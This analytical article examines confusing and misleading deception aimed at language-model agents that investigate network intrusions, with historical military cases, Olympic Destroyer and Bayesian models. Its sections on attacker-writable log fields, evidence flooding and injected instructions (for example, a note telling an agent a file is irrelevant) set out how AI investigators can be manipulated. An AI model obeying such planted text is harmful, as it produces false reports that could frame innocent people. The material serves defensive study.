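# Confusing or misleading an automated investigator: two kinds of deception against language-model analysts of cyber intrusions

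## What are ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception?

Military deception means giving an opponent a false picture so that they act against their own interest. Writers on the subject divide it into two kinds. Ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, keeps several explanations plausible, so that the target delays, spreads its effort or reaches no conclusion. Misleading deception, or M-type, builds up one wrong explanation until the target is confident in it. The distinction came from studying generals and their intelligence staffs, but it applies to anyone who has to work out what happened from evidence an opponent can influence. It now also applies to the language-model agents (language models that can run searches and act on the results) that companies use to investigate break-ins to their networks, because an intruder inside a network can write some of the records those agents read.

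Suppose someone uses a stolen password to copy a company's payroll database. The intruder can't remove every trace of the copying, but can influence the evidence around it. In ambiguity-increasing deception, the intruder leaves signs of four different culprits: a ransom gang, a foreign contractor, a system administrator with a grudge and a salesman about to join a competitor. Each fits part of the record, so the investigator has four half-supported suspects, and the company either watches all four badly or waits for more evidence. In misleading deception, the intruder makes every sign point to one accounts clerk, who did nothing. The investigator names her, and the company suspends her and closes the case while the stolen password still works.

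Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) described the two kinds under these names in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a volume from a research group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, supported by the Central Intelligence Agency. In their essay in the volume, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". Deception in this sense is more than lying, because a person who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone.

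A deceiver has three goals: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target does through that belief, and to benefit from what the target does. Daniel and colleagues complain that people often call a deception successful once it has changed the target's belief, when the proper measure is the benefit. In the payroll case, the belief is that the clerk did it, the action is suspending her and closing the case, and the benefit is continued access. If the investigator blames the clerk but the company resets every password anyway, the intruder has changed a belief and gained very little.

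### Keeping the target unsure

Intelligence analysts usually assume that an enemy's preparations will reveal the real operation as it approaches. A-type deception aims to keep ambiguity high enough to prevent this. The false possibilities have to be plausible and matter enough to the target's safety that he can't ignore them. He may then delay his decision in the hope of better information, which leaves the deceiver free to gather forces and keep the initiative. Or he may try to cover every contingency and spread his forces thinly across them.

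The standard example of ambiguity-increasing deception is Plan Bodyguard, the Allied scheme that protected the Normandy invasion of 1944. To stop Germany from moving troops to the Channel coast from other fronts, the Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some threats more convincing than others, but Daniel and colleagues judge that the sheer number of them still helped to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Hitler needed in France.

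German troops apparently stayed in Norway for Hitler's own reasons, not because of the British deception. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2*, an older field manual on battlefield deception, attributes the garrison to Hitler's belief that Norway was his "zone of destiny", and denies that the British plan had persuaded him. The Allies, who were reading German codes at the time, saw no large movement of troops out of Norway and concluded that the deception was working.

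Plan Barclay was the deception plan for the 1943 invasion of Sicily. Sicily was the obvious next target after the Allied victories in North Africa, and the Germans expected an attack there. The planners had little hope of persuading them to rule it out, so they added alternatives. The British threatened other plausible places in the Mediterranean, then staged two elaborate postponements of these fake invasions to put the date in doubt as well as the location. Later German testimony suggests confusion about both.

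The planners also could add only so many alternatives. According to the U.S. Army's older manual, they dropped simulated threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa. So many threats would have been hard to believe, and the Germans might have guessed that Sicily was the real target because it was almost the only place not threatened.

### Making the target certain and wrong

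M-type deception lowers ambiguity. The deceiver makes one wrong alternative more attractive, so the target concentrates his resources there and is weak everywhere else.

Germany's attack on the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, is the purest case of misleading deception. Germany could not hide the army it was massing along the Soviet border, so it claimed the build-up was an exercise connected with the coming invasion of Britain. Like many observers of Hitler's conduct towards Czechoslovakia and Poland, Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack. That idea seems to have started as a spontaneous rumour, which the Germans noticed and then encouraged. The historian Barton Whaley, quoted by Daniel and colleagues, wrote that it made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

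German secrecy was poor. Dozens of true clues reached the Russians before the attack, but Stalin explained them away as Allied provocation, so the leaks may even have strengthened his false belief. An M-type deception that has gone this far is hard to undo with correct information, because the target already has a way to explain that information away.

The Allies used Fortitude South, the best known of the Normandy deceptions, to convince the Germans that the Normandy landings were the preliminary to a much larger assault at the Pas de Calais, farther up the coast. They simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and arranged agents' reports, rumours and bombing raids to match. They had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing but portrayed a force twice that size, because they had learned from a failed scheme the year before that the Germans would not fear an invasion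 if they thought Britain too weak to mount one. The planners expected the story to collapse soon after the real landings, but powerful German units waited around Calais for six weeks.

### A continuum, and a tendency to slide along it

The four cases are easy to label as one type or the other, but their results fit the two types less neatly, so Daniel and colleagues place outcomes on a continuum. It runs from convinced misdirection, where the target is sure of a false alternative, to utter confusion, where every possibility looks equally likely. Barbarossa is unusually close to the misdirection end. They put Fortitude South, just before the landings, perhaps three-fourths of the way toward that end, because Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure of Calais but still kept troops from Belgium to Cherbourg in case they were mistaken. Pure misdirection is rare because it requires a target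 so sure of the false alternative that he commits everything to it, which prudent commanders seldom do.

The same operation can thus get a different label depending on whether one looks at what the deceiver intended or what the target ended up believing. Deceivers mostly set out to mislead, since that offers the largest benefit. If the target resists the false story, or postpones the choice it was supposed to prompt, the story remains as one more possibility, and the deception changes from M-type to A-type. Suppose the investigator in the payroll case learns that the clerk was on an aeroplane that night. The frame-up has failed, but the investigator now has a lot of evidence that no longer fits anyone, and the intruder has more time.

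Daniel and colleagues thought that deceptions generally shift from misleading (M-type) to ambiguity-increasing (A-type). The Normandy deception as a whole seems to have shifted the other way. The U.S. Army's older manual describes it as beginning as A-type, with many threatened landing sites, and ending as predominantly M-type. The same manual treats most real deceptions as mixtures in which one type dominates. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a misleading plan decays into ambiguity when the target won't accept it, and the Germans largely accepted Calais as the landing site.

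A-type deception is not just a failed attempt to mislead. Whaley, who had drawn a similar distinction earlier, was interested in how deception produces surprise and considered misdirection the better aim. Daniel and Herbig call A-type deception the less elegant kind but don't rank it lower, because confusion may serve the deceiver just as well. They also acknowledge that it is hard to show that either kind worked, since a misled target may already have held the false belief, and a confused target may have been uncertain enough to be confused without the deception.

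Current U.S. Army doctrine, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), keeps the distinction but calls misleading deception "ambiguity-decreasing". Ambiguity-increasing deception presents the enemy with several plausible courses of action and is expected to cause delay, paralysis or scattered forces. Planners often direct it at commanders who are indecisive or avoid risk. Ambiguity-decreasing deception aims to leave the enemy "especially certain and very wrong". It tends to suit targets who are strong-minded and accept more risk. It is harder to plan because it works on what the target already believes, and so requires detailed knowledge of how the target gathers and handles information. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) still uses the 1980 labels, A-type and M-type, and gives Bodyguard as its example of A-type.

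### How an automated investigator works

An automated investigator is a language-model agent that queries logs and other records of a suspected intrusion and reports what happened. Its way of gathering and handling information is easier to describe than a general staff's.

Its evidence is telemetry, the large volume of records that computers and networks produce automatically, such as logins, processes and connections. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated company to test such agents. The simulator produces separate streams of records for logins, emails, files, running programs, devices, print jobs, network traffic, administrators' actions and more. Together they contain hundreds of thousands of events, only a tiny fraction of which relate to the attack.

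Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple investigator in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. It receives an alert, a notice from detection software that something looks wrong. In their experiment the alert text was only "Suspicious behaviour", together with an overview of the network log: how many events there were, which warnings were most frequent, and which addresses appeared most often.
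2. It forms queries. The model picks up to four from a prepared set, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords for a search of the plain-text logs.
3. It reads the records. An ordinary program runs the searches, and a second call to the model summarises what came back. One such summary centred on 286 failed logins to a single account from a single address.
4. It revises its account. A third call to the model, working from the summary, decides whether the activity is malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of further investigation. If more is needed, the loop starts again with the findings so far. Eilertsen and his co-authors allowed two passes.
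5. It writes a report, with a verdict, a level of confidence, the evidence and suggested next steps.

Searching makes a large difference. When the researchers gave four models only the alert and the overview, none of them called the attack malicious in any of 100 runs. With the full loop, the models did so in 81 to 100 of 100 runs. The models were small and the test used a single attack, so the exact figures matter less than the gap.

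Other investigators have more freedom than this one to choose what to search for and when to stop, but they follow the same cycle. Amouyal and colleagues describe it as forming hypotheses from sparse evidence, designing queries to test them and revising beliefs along the way, and they warn that an early mistake limits every later search. A false record planted by an intruder (as opposed to a prompt injection, which is text containing instructions for the model) can affect the agent's conclusion. If the agent reads the record early and believes it, the record therefore also affects which other records the agent looks at.

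One of the two main jobs organisations give these agents is alert triage, which means deciding whether a security alert can be closed or needs further investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that the two possible errors have different consequences. Sending a harmless alert onward wastes an analyst's time, while a closed alert may never be reviewed again, so a real attack behind it can continue undetected.

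The other job is root cause analysis, or working out which fault or event produced an observed failure. In an intrusion, this means tracing the damage back to how the intruder got in. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends establishing the sequence of events, the machines and other assets involved in each, and the people or groups behind them. *SherAgent* (2026) includes an instruction for an agent to find the root cause and the first point of entry. The instruction lists candidates such as a downloaded file or a guessed password, and forbids speculation beyond the logs.

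Such agents are already in commercial use. In *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) reported in June that Google's triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, taking about 60 seconds to do work that typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes much the same cycle, in which the agent makes a first assessment, gathers evidence, runs further searches based on what it has found, and gives a verdict with a confidence level and an explanation. If the agent first assesses the alert as low risk, it ends the investigation there.

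## What does each kind look like in the evidence of an intrusion?

With either kind of deception, the investigator examines a mix of records that the intruder wrote and records that the intruder could not access.

### Records an intruder can write

An outsider with no password can still put text in a company's logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no account, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log entry after the company has collected it. That attacker still chooses the web address in each request, the browser's description of itself and the username typed at a login page. The company's servers record all three because security logs exist partly to record suspicious requests.

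Cloud log entries mix the intruder's text with the provider's own observations. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) separate the fields a client supplies, such as the names of stored files, from those the cloud provider fills in, such as which credential made the request. The provider copies the client's text unchanged, so a genuine log can contain a misleading file name. They worry that an agent's report could then pass invented signs of an attack to a human analyst, who would trust them because the rest of the report is well supported.

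An intruder with an administrator's rights can also delete or alter the logs on any machine those rights cover. Copies held elsewhere are harder to tamper with. According to *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024), a mathematical analysis, altering evidence at a single point may not be enough, because the forger has to cover every path by which the original could reach the examiner. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging scheme for smart devices in which each device holds receipts for its dealings with others, and those receipts stay valid even if someone deletes every log on the device under investigation.

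An analyst can easily misread even a record that is hard to forge. Suppose the intruder in the payroll case logs in once with the accounts clerk's password. The login record is genuine and the provider recorded the correct account, but an analyst could wrongly conclude that the clerk logged in.

Much of the evidence of an attack is in fields the intruder could have written. The web address may contain the malicious request itself, and the file names may show what the intruder was looking for. An investigator who discarded these fields would know when somebody connected, and from where, but often not what they tried to do. So the investigator has to read them alongside the fields the intruder couldn't write, and keep track of who could have written each. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". Forensic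 examiners of cars have the same problem, and *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) recommends asking how someone could have created, deleted or altered each item.

### Five ways to interfere with an investigation

Anti-forensics is the usual name for deliberate interference with digital evidence. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 publications on it. Falsifying or manipulating data was the most studied technique, with 42 papers, ahead of hiding data, with 29. The review found none on interference with investigations that use AI.

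Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, extend the older categories to investigations in which a language model reads the evidence. They follow a piece of evidence through the investigation and ask at each step how an adversary could interfere. This gives five techniques:

1. Destruction. The intruder gets rid of the evidence before anyone examines it, for example by wiping the payroll server's log.
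2. Hiding. The evidence still exists but the investigator does not find it. If an agent reads only text, a picture of a document may be hidden from it while a human reads the same picture at a glance.
3. Obstruction. The investigator finds the evidence but cannot process all of it. The older form crashes or overloads a forensic tool. With a language model, the evidence may exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, or a program may cut off the end without warning. Models also miss more as the text gets longer, even below the limit.
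4. Modification. The investigator reads the evidence, and some of it is false or misleading. The intruder may have altered a record, invented one or put a genuine one in a false context, such as a real receipt planted to support an alibi.
5. Injection. The evidence contains something that acts on the reader, such as an instruction that a model obeys.

Only injection is new with language models. The other four are much older, though hiding, obstruction and modification each take a new form when a model analyzes the evidence.

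Whether a deception counts as injection or hiding can depend on who reads the evidence. Breitinger et al. give the example of white text on a white page that tells an agent to treat a file as irrelevant. This is injection for the model, which reads the extracted text, but hiding for a human examiner looking at the page.

### A false claim and an instruction

Modification and injection can look alike, since both may consist of a sentence that the intruder wrote. A note on the payroll server stating that the clerk ran the export is planted evidence, a claim that works only if the investigator accepts it as true. A note telling the investigator to leave the export out of the report is prompt injection, an instruction that works if the investigator follows it, regardless of what the investigator would otherwise have concluded.

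Some sentences could be either kind of deception. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a human reads "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a language model may treat it as an order. Nobody can fully predict whether a model will read such a sentence as a claim or an order, because the model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text.

Their own demonstration has this problem. In a note planted beside two photographs of rhinoceroses, they claimed that an automated classifier had identified the animals as triceratops and told the reader to disregard the rhinoceros label. A small model that could not view the photographs reported that there were no pictures classified as rhinos, and cited the note. It may have accepted the claim or followed the instruction, and a single run can't show which because the note contained both.

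The distinction matters for defence because most defences against prompt injection look for instructions. One detector that Breitinger and colleagues discuss gives a model an instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text makes the model abandon it. A false login time would not trigger this alarm, because it gives the model no reason to abandon the instruction. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested three detectors on planted diagnoses of system faults that were plausible but wrong. Two flagged none of them and the third flagged 15%.

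Training a detector to recognise instructions may make it worse at flagging falsehoods. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) checks whether instruction-like text in a retrieved document conflicts with what the user asked for. Its developers also tested it on documents that merely stated something untrue, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season. It flagged 14.3% of these before training for its main task and 0.7% afterwards.

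Detectors designed to find false information do better, but mainly when the falsehood is obvious. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reliably caught overtly poisoned documents but almost never caught small edits to existing text, such as an intruder makes by changing one name in a genuine-looking record.

A false claim that gets past the detectors may still fail to mislead the model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models, though models have accepted false accounts in other experiments. Compromised evidence and attacks through prompts need separate tests, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, accordingly lists them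 as different items.

### Where the two kinds of deception fit

A-type and M-type deception are defined by the state of belief the intruder wants to produce. Neither corresponds to particular techniques on this list, which classifies what the intruder did to a piece of evidence.

An intruder can alter records for either kind of deception. If four altered records all implicate the clerk, the deception is M-type, but if they implicate the clerk, the contractor, the administrator and the salesman, it is A-type. The individual alterations might be equally small and hard to detect in both cases, so an investigator who examined each record alone could not tell which kind it was. Schneider and colleagues mention research on M-type deception, specifically on how an insider could automate actions on a computer to implicate an innocent person.

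Modification can also serve only to conceal. Digital cameras leave a faint pattern in their pictures that investigators can use to identify the camera. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced this pattern with a second camera's. This was misleading deception, because the picture then matched the wrong camera. In another experiment, researchers sought anonymity and broke the match with the original camera, which mainly prevents a correct identification.

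Intruders can also destroy or hide evidence, and the effect depends on what the remaining evidence supports. If an intruder has framed the clerk, deleting the booking that would have shown she was on a flight at the time strengthens the false case against her. An intruder who has framed nobody but deletes the only record of where the connection came from may leave the company suspecting many of its staff.

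Obstruction by volume is the technique most easily confused with A-type deception. If an intruder fills the logs with a million failed connections to a printer, the investigator may take longer, spread its searches too widely or give up, which are the same results an intruder wants from A-type deception. But A-type deception requires false possibilities that the target can't ignore, and the investigator can ignore the printer errors because they don't suggest another culprit.

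The two kinds would affect an investigator with unlimited time and a perfect memory differently. The printer errors would hardly hinder it, because after reading them all it would have the same question and the same evidence as before. The four half-supported suspects would still be a problem, because the records fit all four and rereading them wouldn't change that. It would need another record that fits one suspect and not the others. Real investigators can often filter out noise with an ordinary search, but a search that filtered out plausible alternatives might also filter out the truth.

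A flood of entries can even have the intended effect of M-type deception. If it pushes the clerk's alibi past the point where the program stops reading, the agent may confidently name her even though nobody gave it new evidence against her.

Injection doesn't fit the two kinds well, because it can bypass the weighing of evidence. An attacker could instruct the agent to name the clerk or to report the case as inconclusive. Readers of the report would then be misled or left unsure, but they could learn little from the verdict about how well the agent resists false evidence. To test that, an experimenter has to plant records that contain no instructions.

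### Olympic Destroyer

The malware Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony. It disabled display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, so visitors could not print their tickets. The attackers also tried to mislead investigators about who was responsible. The evidence contains both kinds of deception, although the investigators were human, their question was narrower than the ones automated investigators usually get, and most of the suspicious clues were in the program's code instead of in telemetry.

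To mislead investigators, the attackers forged a hidden list that Microsoft's tools usually put in the programs they build. The list records the components that went into a program, and analysts can sometimes use it to link programs by the same developers. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that the list in the part of the malware that wipes files was a 100% match with earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group widely believed to be North Korean, and matched no other file known to the company. Vitaly Kamluk, a research head at Kaspersky, said in ITPro's *Kaspersky: North Korea framed for Winter Olympics malware* that the attackers had predicted someone would find this evidence and had counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

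The fingerprint was strong evidence against Lazarus, but an analyst who relied on it alone would have blamed the wrong group. Several other things did not fit Lazarus. Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony. The malware protected part of itself with the password "123", where Lazarus had used passwords of more than 30 characters. In a technical follow-up, Kaspersky showed that the hidden list described a program built with one version of Microsoft's tools, while the code could only have come from a much later version. The researchers also found another copy of the component, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had started, in which the list was genuine.

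Other analysts had meanwhile identified other suspects, including APT3 and APT10, two hacking groups thought to be Chinese, and those behind NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, reviewed the suspects in February 2018.

| Suspect | Clue | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | A file name resembling those in malware used against a bank in Bangladesh, and the same unusual way of wiping large files | Both were publicly documented, so anyone could have imitated them |
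| APT3 | 18.5% of the code shared with the group's password-stealing tool | The tool was based on a program that anyone can download |
| APT10 | A function for generating encryption keys, reportedly used by no other group | Talos gave none, and thought it might be a real slip |
| NotPetya's authors | Similar ways of spreading through a network, and unused fragments of a published attack program | The fragments could be a trap for analysts or the remains of an abandoned feature |

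Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not allow an unambiguous attribution. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) offered an A-type explanation, that the mixture of code from different groups might be an attempt to "dilute evidence and confuse researchers".

It is hard to say how much of that confusion was deliberate. Hackers reuse each other's code and download the same free tools, so some overlap with APT3 would be unsurprising even if nobody meant to implicate it. Daniel and colleagues had the same difficulty with military cases. The forged fingerprint, however, could not have got there by accident.

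Exposing the forgery did not identify the attackers either. Kaspersky thought it unlikely that Lazarus had planted a false trail to itself. The attackers had also used internet services associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but someone might have been framing Sofacy too. The company wrote of "muddied waters" and left the question open. The deception had shifted from M-type to A-type, as Daniel and colleagues described.

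Records that the attackers couldn't reach were only partly helpful. The malware had cleared the event logs on the computers it hit, but one victim's network gateway kept its own log, which showed connections to a server in Argentina. The company that sold the server supplied the buyer's name, email address and network address. The buyer had chosen the name and email address, and the network address, though actually observed, belonged to a service that hides its customers' locations.

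In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also accuses them of making the code look like the work of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. These are accusations, not findings by a court. If they are true, the attackers wanted investigators to blame North Korea, but for a while they mostly left investigators unsure who was responsible.

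## How can the difference between the two be put into numbers?

A-type and M-type deception differ in what they do to an investigator's beliefs, and Bayes' rule is probability theory's standard rule for how evidence should change beliefs. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another. New evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

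*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) illustrates the rule with two boxes. One box holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Somebody draws a white ball from one of the boxes. A white ball is certain from the all-white box and has a 1 in 13 chance from the mixed box, so the likelihood ratio is 13. If the boxes were equally likely before the draw, the all-white box now has a probability of about 93%. If the all-white box was 13 times less likely than the mixed box, the draw makes them equally likely.

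The other quantity needed is entropy, which measures how evenly belief is spread over the possible explanations. It is the sum, over all the explanations, of each one's probability times the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. With four explanations, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one of them is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. A note in the 1980 volume by Daniel and colleagues lists "measure of ambiguity" among the names communications theorists use for entropy.

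### The payroll case in numbers

Suppose the investigator in the payroll case is considering four explanations. The true one is that an outsider with a stolen password copied the database. The rivals are that the accounts clerk did it, or the contractor, or the administrator. From records the intruder couldn't reach, the investigator gives the truth a probability of 0.70 and each rival 0.10, which makes the entropy 1.36 bits. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

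The intruder now plants three false records. Each is five times as likely if one particular suspect is guilty as under any other explanation.

In the A-type version, a separate record points to each rival. Each rival's 0.10 becomes 0.50, and the truth keeps its 0.70. Dividing these figures by their sum, 2.20, gives probabilities of 0.32 for the truth and 0.23 for each rival. The truth still leads, but entropy has risen to 1.98 bits, almost the maximum. If each record had a ratio of 7, all four explanations would be equally probable.

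In the M-type version, all three records point to the clerk. Their ratios multiply to 125, so her 0.10 becomes 12.5. After the same rescaling, she has a probability of 0.93, the truth has 0.05, and entropy falls to 0.42 bits. The intruder planted as many records as in the A-type version, each equally strong, but reduced the probability of the truth far more by pointing them all at one person.

Low entropy therefore doesn't mean that an investigation is going well. The misled investigator's entropy is lower than it was before the deception, so entropy is only useful alongside the probability of the truth. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), which concerns agents that hide where they are heading, scores each kind of deception separately. Its score for "exaggeration", which resembles M-type, is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus that of the most likely decoy. The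 deceiver wants this score to be low, and it reaches 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy. In the payroll case, it falls from 1.60 to 0.12 in the M-type version but only to 1.09 in the A-type version. The score for "ambiguity" adds up the differences between the goals' probabilities. It falls from 3.60 to 0.55 in the A-type version and rises to 5.64 in the M-type version.

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, treat drowning out evidence or blocking access to it as causes of uncertainty, and imitating real messages as a cause of false belief. Like the flood of printer errors, drowning out or blocking evidence isn't quite A-type deception. If noise hid every further record in the payroll case, the investigator's uncertainty would stay at 1.36 bits instead of rising to 1.98.

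### Adding suspicion

So far the investigator has treated every record as genuine. Suppose it now allows that someone may have fabricated them. Let f be the probability, before it sees the records, that a fabricator is involved, and assume that these records are as likely with a fabricator as with real guilt.

If the clerk is innocent, the records could have come about in two ways. With probability 1 − f there is no fabricator, and the records are L times less probable than if she were guilty. With probability f there is one, and the records are just as probable as if she were guilty. The likelihood ratio against her therefore shrinks from L to

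1 / ((1 − f)/L + f)

However large L becomes, this can't exceed 1/f.

With f = 0.1, the limit is 10, and the combined ratio of 125 against the clerk falls to 9.3. In the A-type version, each record's ratio falls from 5 to 3.6.

| Situation | Truth | Strongest rival | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deception | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| A-type, records taken at face value | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.98 |
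| A-type, with suspicion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| M-type, records taken at face value | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| M-type, with suspicion | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.48 |

Suspicion restores about half of the support that the true explanation lost to the M-type deception, but only a fifth of what it lost to the A-type. This is because the M-type deception, a frame-up, relied on a very large ratio, and the limit cuts large ratios most. The investigator still considers the wrong person the most likely culprit but is now unsure, so the deception has shifted from M-type towards A-type, as the military deceptions often did.

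This protection also weakens genuine evidence. If the clerk really had copied the database, the investigator would discount three genuine records against her just as much, and would be only 51% sure that she was guilty.

D'Agostini derives a similar limit for evidence reported by a witness. His "lie factor" is the probability that the witness reports something that didn't happen, divided by the probability that the witness correctly reports something that did. The report's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by this factor. If a colleague looks at the ball and lies about its colour one time in six, the lie factor is 1/5, and the ratio for a white ball drops from 13 to 3.8. By the same reasoning, the forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer deserved no more weight than the analysts' confidence that nobody would forge one.

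### What the result depends on

The calculation treated the three records against the clerk as either all fabricated or all genuine. If the investigator instead doubts each record separately, each ratio shrinks to 3.6, but together they still multiply to about 46, so the probability of the truth recovers only to 0.13. D'Agostini points out that doubts about honesty greatly weaken one very strong piece of evidence but barely affect ten weak, independent pieces with the same total strength.

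By contrast, the investigator doubted the A-type records one at a time. That is reasonable if they look like three unrelated clues, but the same intruder planted them all. If the investigator suspects this and thinks every culprit equally likely to have scattered the clues, the probability it gives the truth recovers to 0.65, almost where it started. If only the outsider would have had a reason to scatter them, that probability reaches 0.86, higher than before the deception. So suspicion helps more against M-type deception only if the investigator suspects a frame-up more readily than deliberate scattering.

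The ratio of 125 also assumes that the records are independent, meaning that under any given explanation, finding one doesn't change the probability of finding the others. If all three came from a single forged login session, they might be no stronger evidence than one record. The clerk's probability would then be 0.36, and the true explanation would still be the most likely at 0.50. Counting one clue three times causes a much larger error when all three records point to the same person.

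Agreement among witnesses can weaken a case if they share a hidden fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for police identity parades, using experiments that imply a witness picks a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. It assumes that one parade in 10,000 is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. The probability of guilt then peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide weaker evidence than three. If one parade in 100 is that badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

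Extra evidence stops helping in the payroll formula, but in the parades it weakens the case for guilt. This is because witnesses are more likely to agree when the parade is biased than when it is fair and the suspect is guilty. Adding evidence to a frame-up would likewise make it less convincing if the evidence were tidier than real evidence usually is.

Finally, nobody knows the true value of f, and the result is quite sensitive to it. At f = 0.01 the clerk still has a probability of 0.86, but at about f = 0.14 she and the true explanation are equally probable. A real intruder also chooses whether to fabricate, and may allow for the investigator's suspicion. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, model this as a game in which an attacker heads for one of two targets while a defender divides resources between them. The defender knows that the attacker may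 feint, and the attacker randomly mixes direct and indirect routes so that its movements reveal less.

If the investigator knew how an intruder slants the evidence, it could correct for the slant. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender and a rational receiver, and in that model a predictable bias doesn't distort what the receiver believes. Added noise is harder to deal with because the receiver can't predict it and so can't subtract it.

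### Wrong answers, no answers and late answers

Which deception did more harm depends on what the investigator does with these probabilities and how serious its mistakes are. An action threshold is the probability above which naming a cause is better than abstaining (reporting that the evidence is insufficient).

Suppose the company loses 10 from a wrong answer, 4 from no answer because a human has to take over, and nothing from a right answer. Naming an explanation with probability p then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 4 when p is above 0.6. Before the deception, the investigator correctly names the outsider. After the A-type deception, no explanation has a probability above 0.6, so the investigator abstains and the company loses 4. After the M-type deception, it names the clerk and the company loses 10. With suspicion at f = 0.1, it abstains after either deception,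 so the two do equal harm.

If the attack is still spreading, so that giving no answer carries a penalty of 8, the threshold for answering drops to 0.2. The true explanation still leads at 0.32, so the investigator names it and the A-type deception fails completely. The M-type deception still results in a penalty of 10, even when the investigator suspects deception.

A-type deception can do more harm than a frame-up if the confidence threshold doesn't match the losses involved. A company might require 60% confidence for every attack, including one so destructive that reaching no answer means a loss of 12. It would then lose 12 to the confusion and 10 to the frame-up.

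The harm from a late answer depends on how late it is. If each hour of waiting counts as 1 unit of harm, an A-type deception does 3 units of harm when a decisive record turns up after three hours, and 24 when it turns up after a day. A wrong answer can also cause a delay, possibly a longer one, because the company has closed the case and nobody is looking for the decisive record.

In alert triage, confusion therefore does much less harm than a wrongly closed alert, unless there is a lot of confusion. The difference is smaller in root cause analysis during a live attack, when the company can't easily wait.

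Sometimes the explanation hardly matters, for example when the company would reset every password anyway. Rostobaya and colleagues criticise earlier work on deceptive movement for measuring what the observer believes but not how those beliefs affect what the observer does. In their own game, they count the resources that end up defending the real target.

### Reese's and Moose's models

Two essays in the 1980 volume model the target's decision more formally. William Reese imagines an army, Green, that will attack through one of two valleys. Its opponent, Purple, has too few troops to guard both. Purple receives a report that Green's tanks are massing in the eastern valley. It can either believe the report, or assume it is a lie and prepare an ambush in the western valley.

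In the simplest version, Purple gains 1 by believing a true report, gains s by recognizing a lie, and loses s if it misjudges the report. Reese estimates s, the value of surprise, at about 3 to 5 from historical battles. Each side has to be unpredictable, so its best strategy is to choose at random in fixed proportions. With s = 3, Green lies 40% of the time and Purple believes the report 60% of the time. Purple loses 0.6 on average, but would gain 1 if it could rule out lying. If f in the payroll case were as high as 0.4, no package of evidence could have a ratio above 2.5.

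Green does even better if it can find out whether Purple believed the lie, because it can then avoid the ambush, and Purple's average loss rises from 0.6 to 1. An intruder who can read the security team's email has much the same advantage.

Reese then lets Purple wait for more information. If the chance of discovering the truth in time is below one half, Purple should never wait. If the chance is above one half, Purple should mostly wait and otherwise believe the report. For example, with s = 3 and a 60% chance of timely discovery, it should wait about 77% of the time. Reese suggests this helps explain why deception succeeds so often, since a target that overestimates its chance of discovering the truth in time will wait too long.

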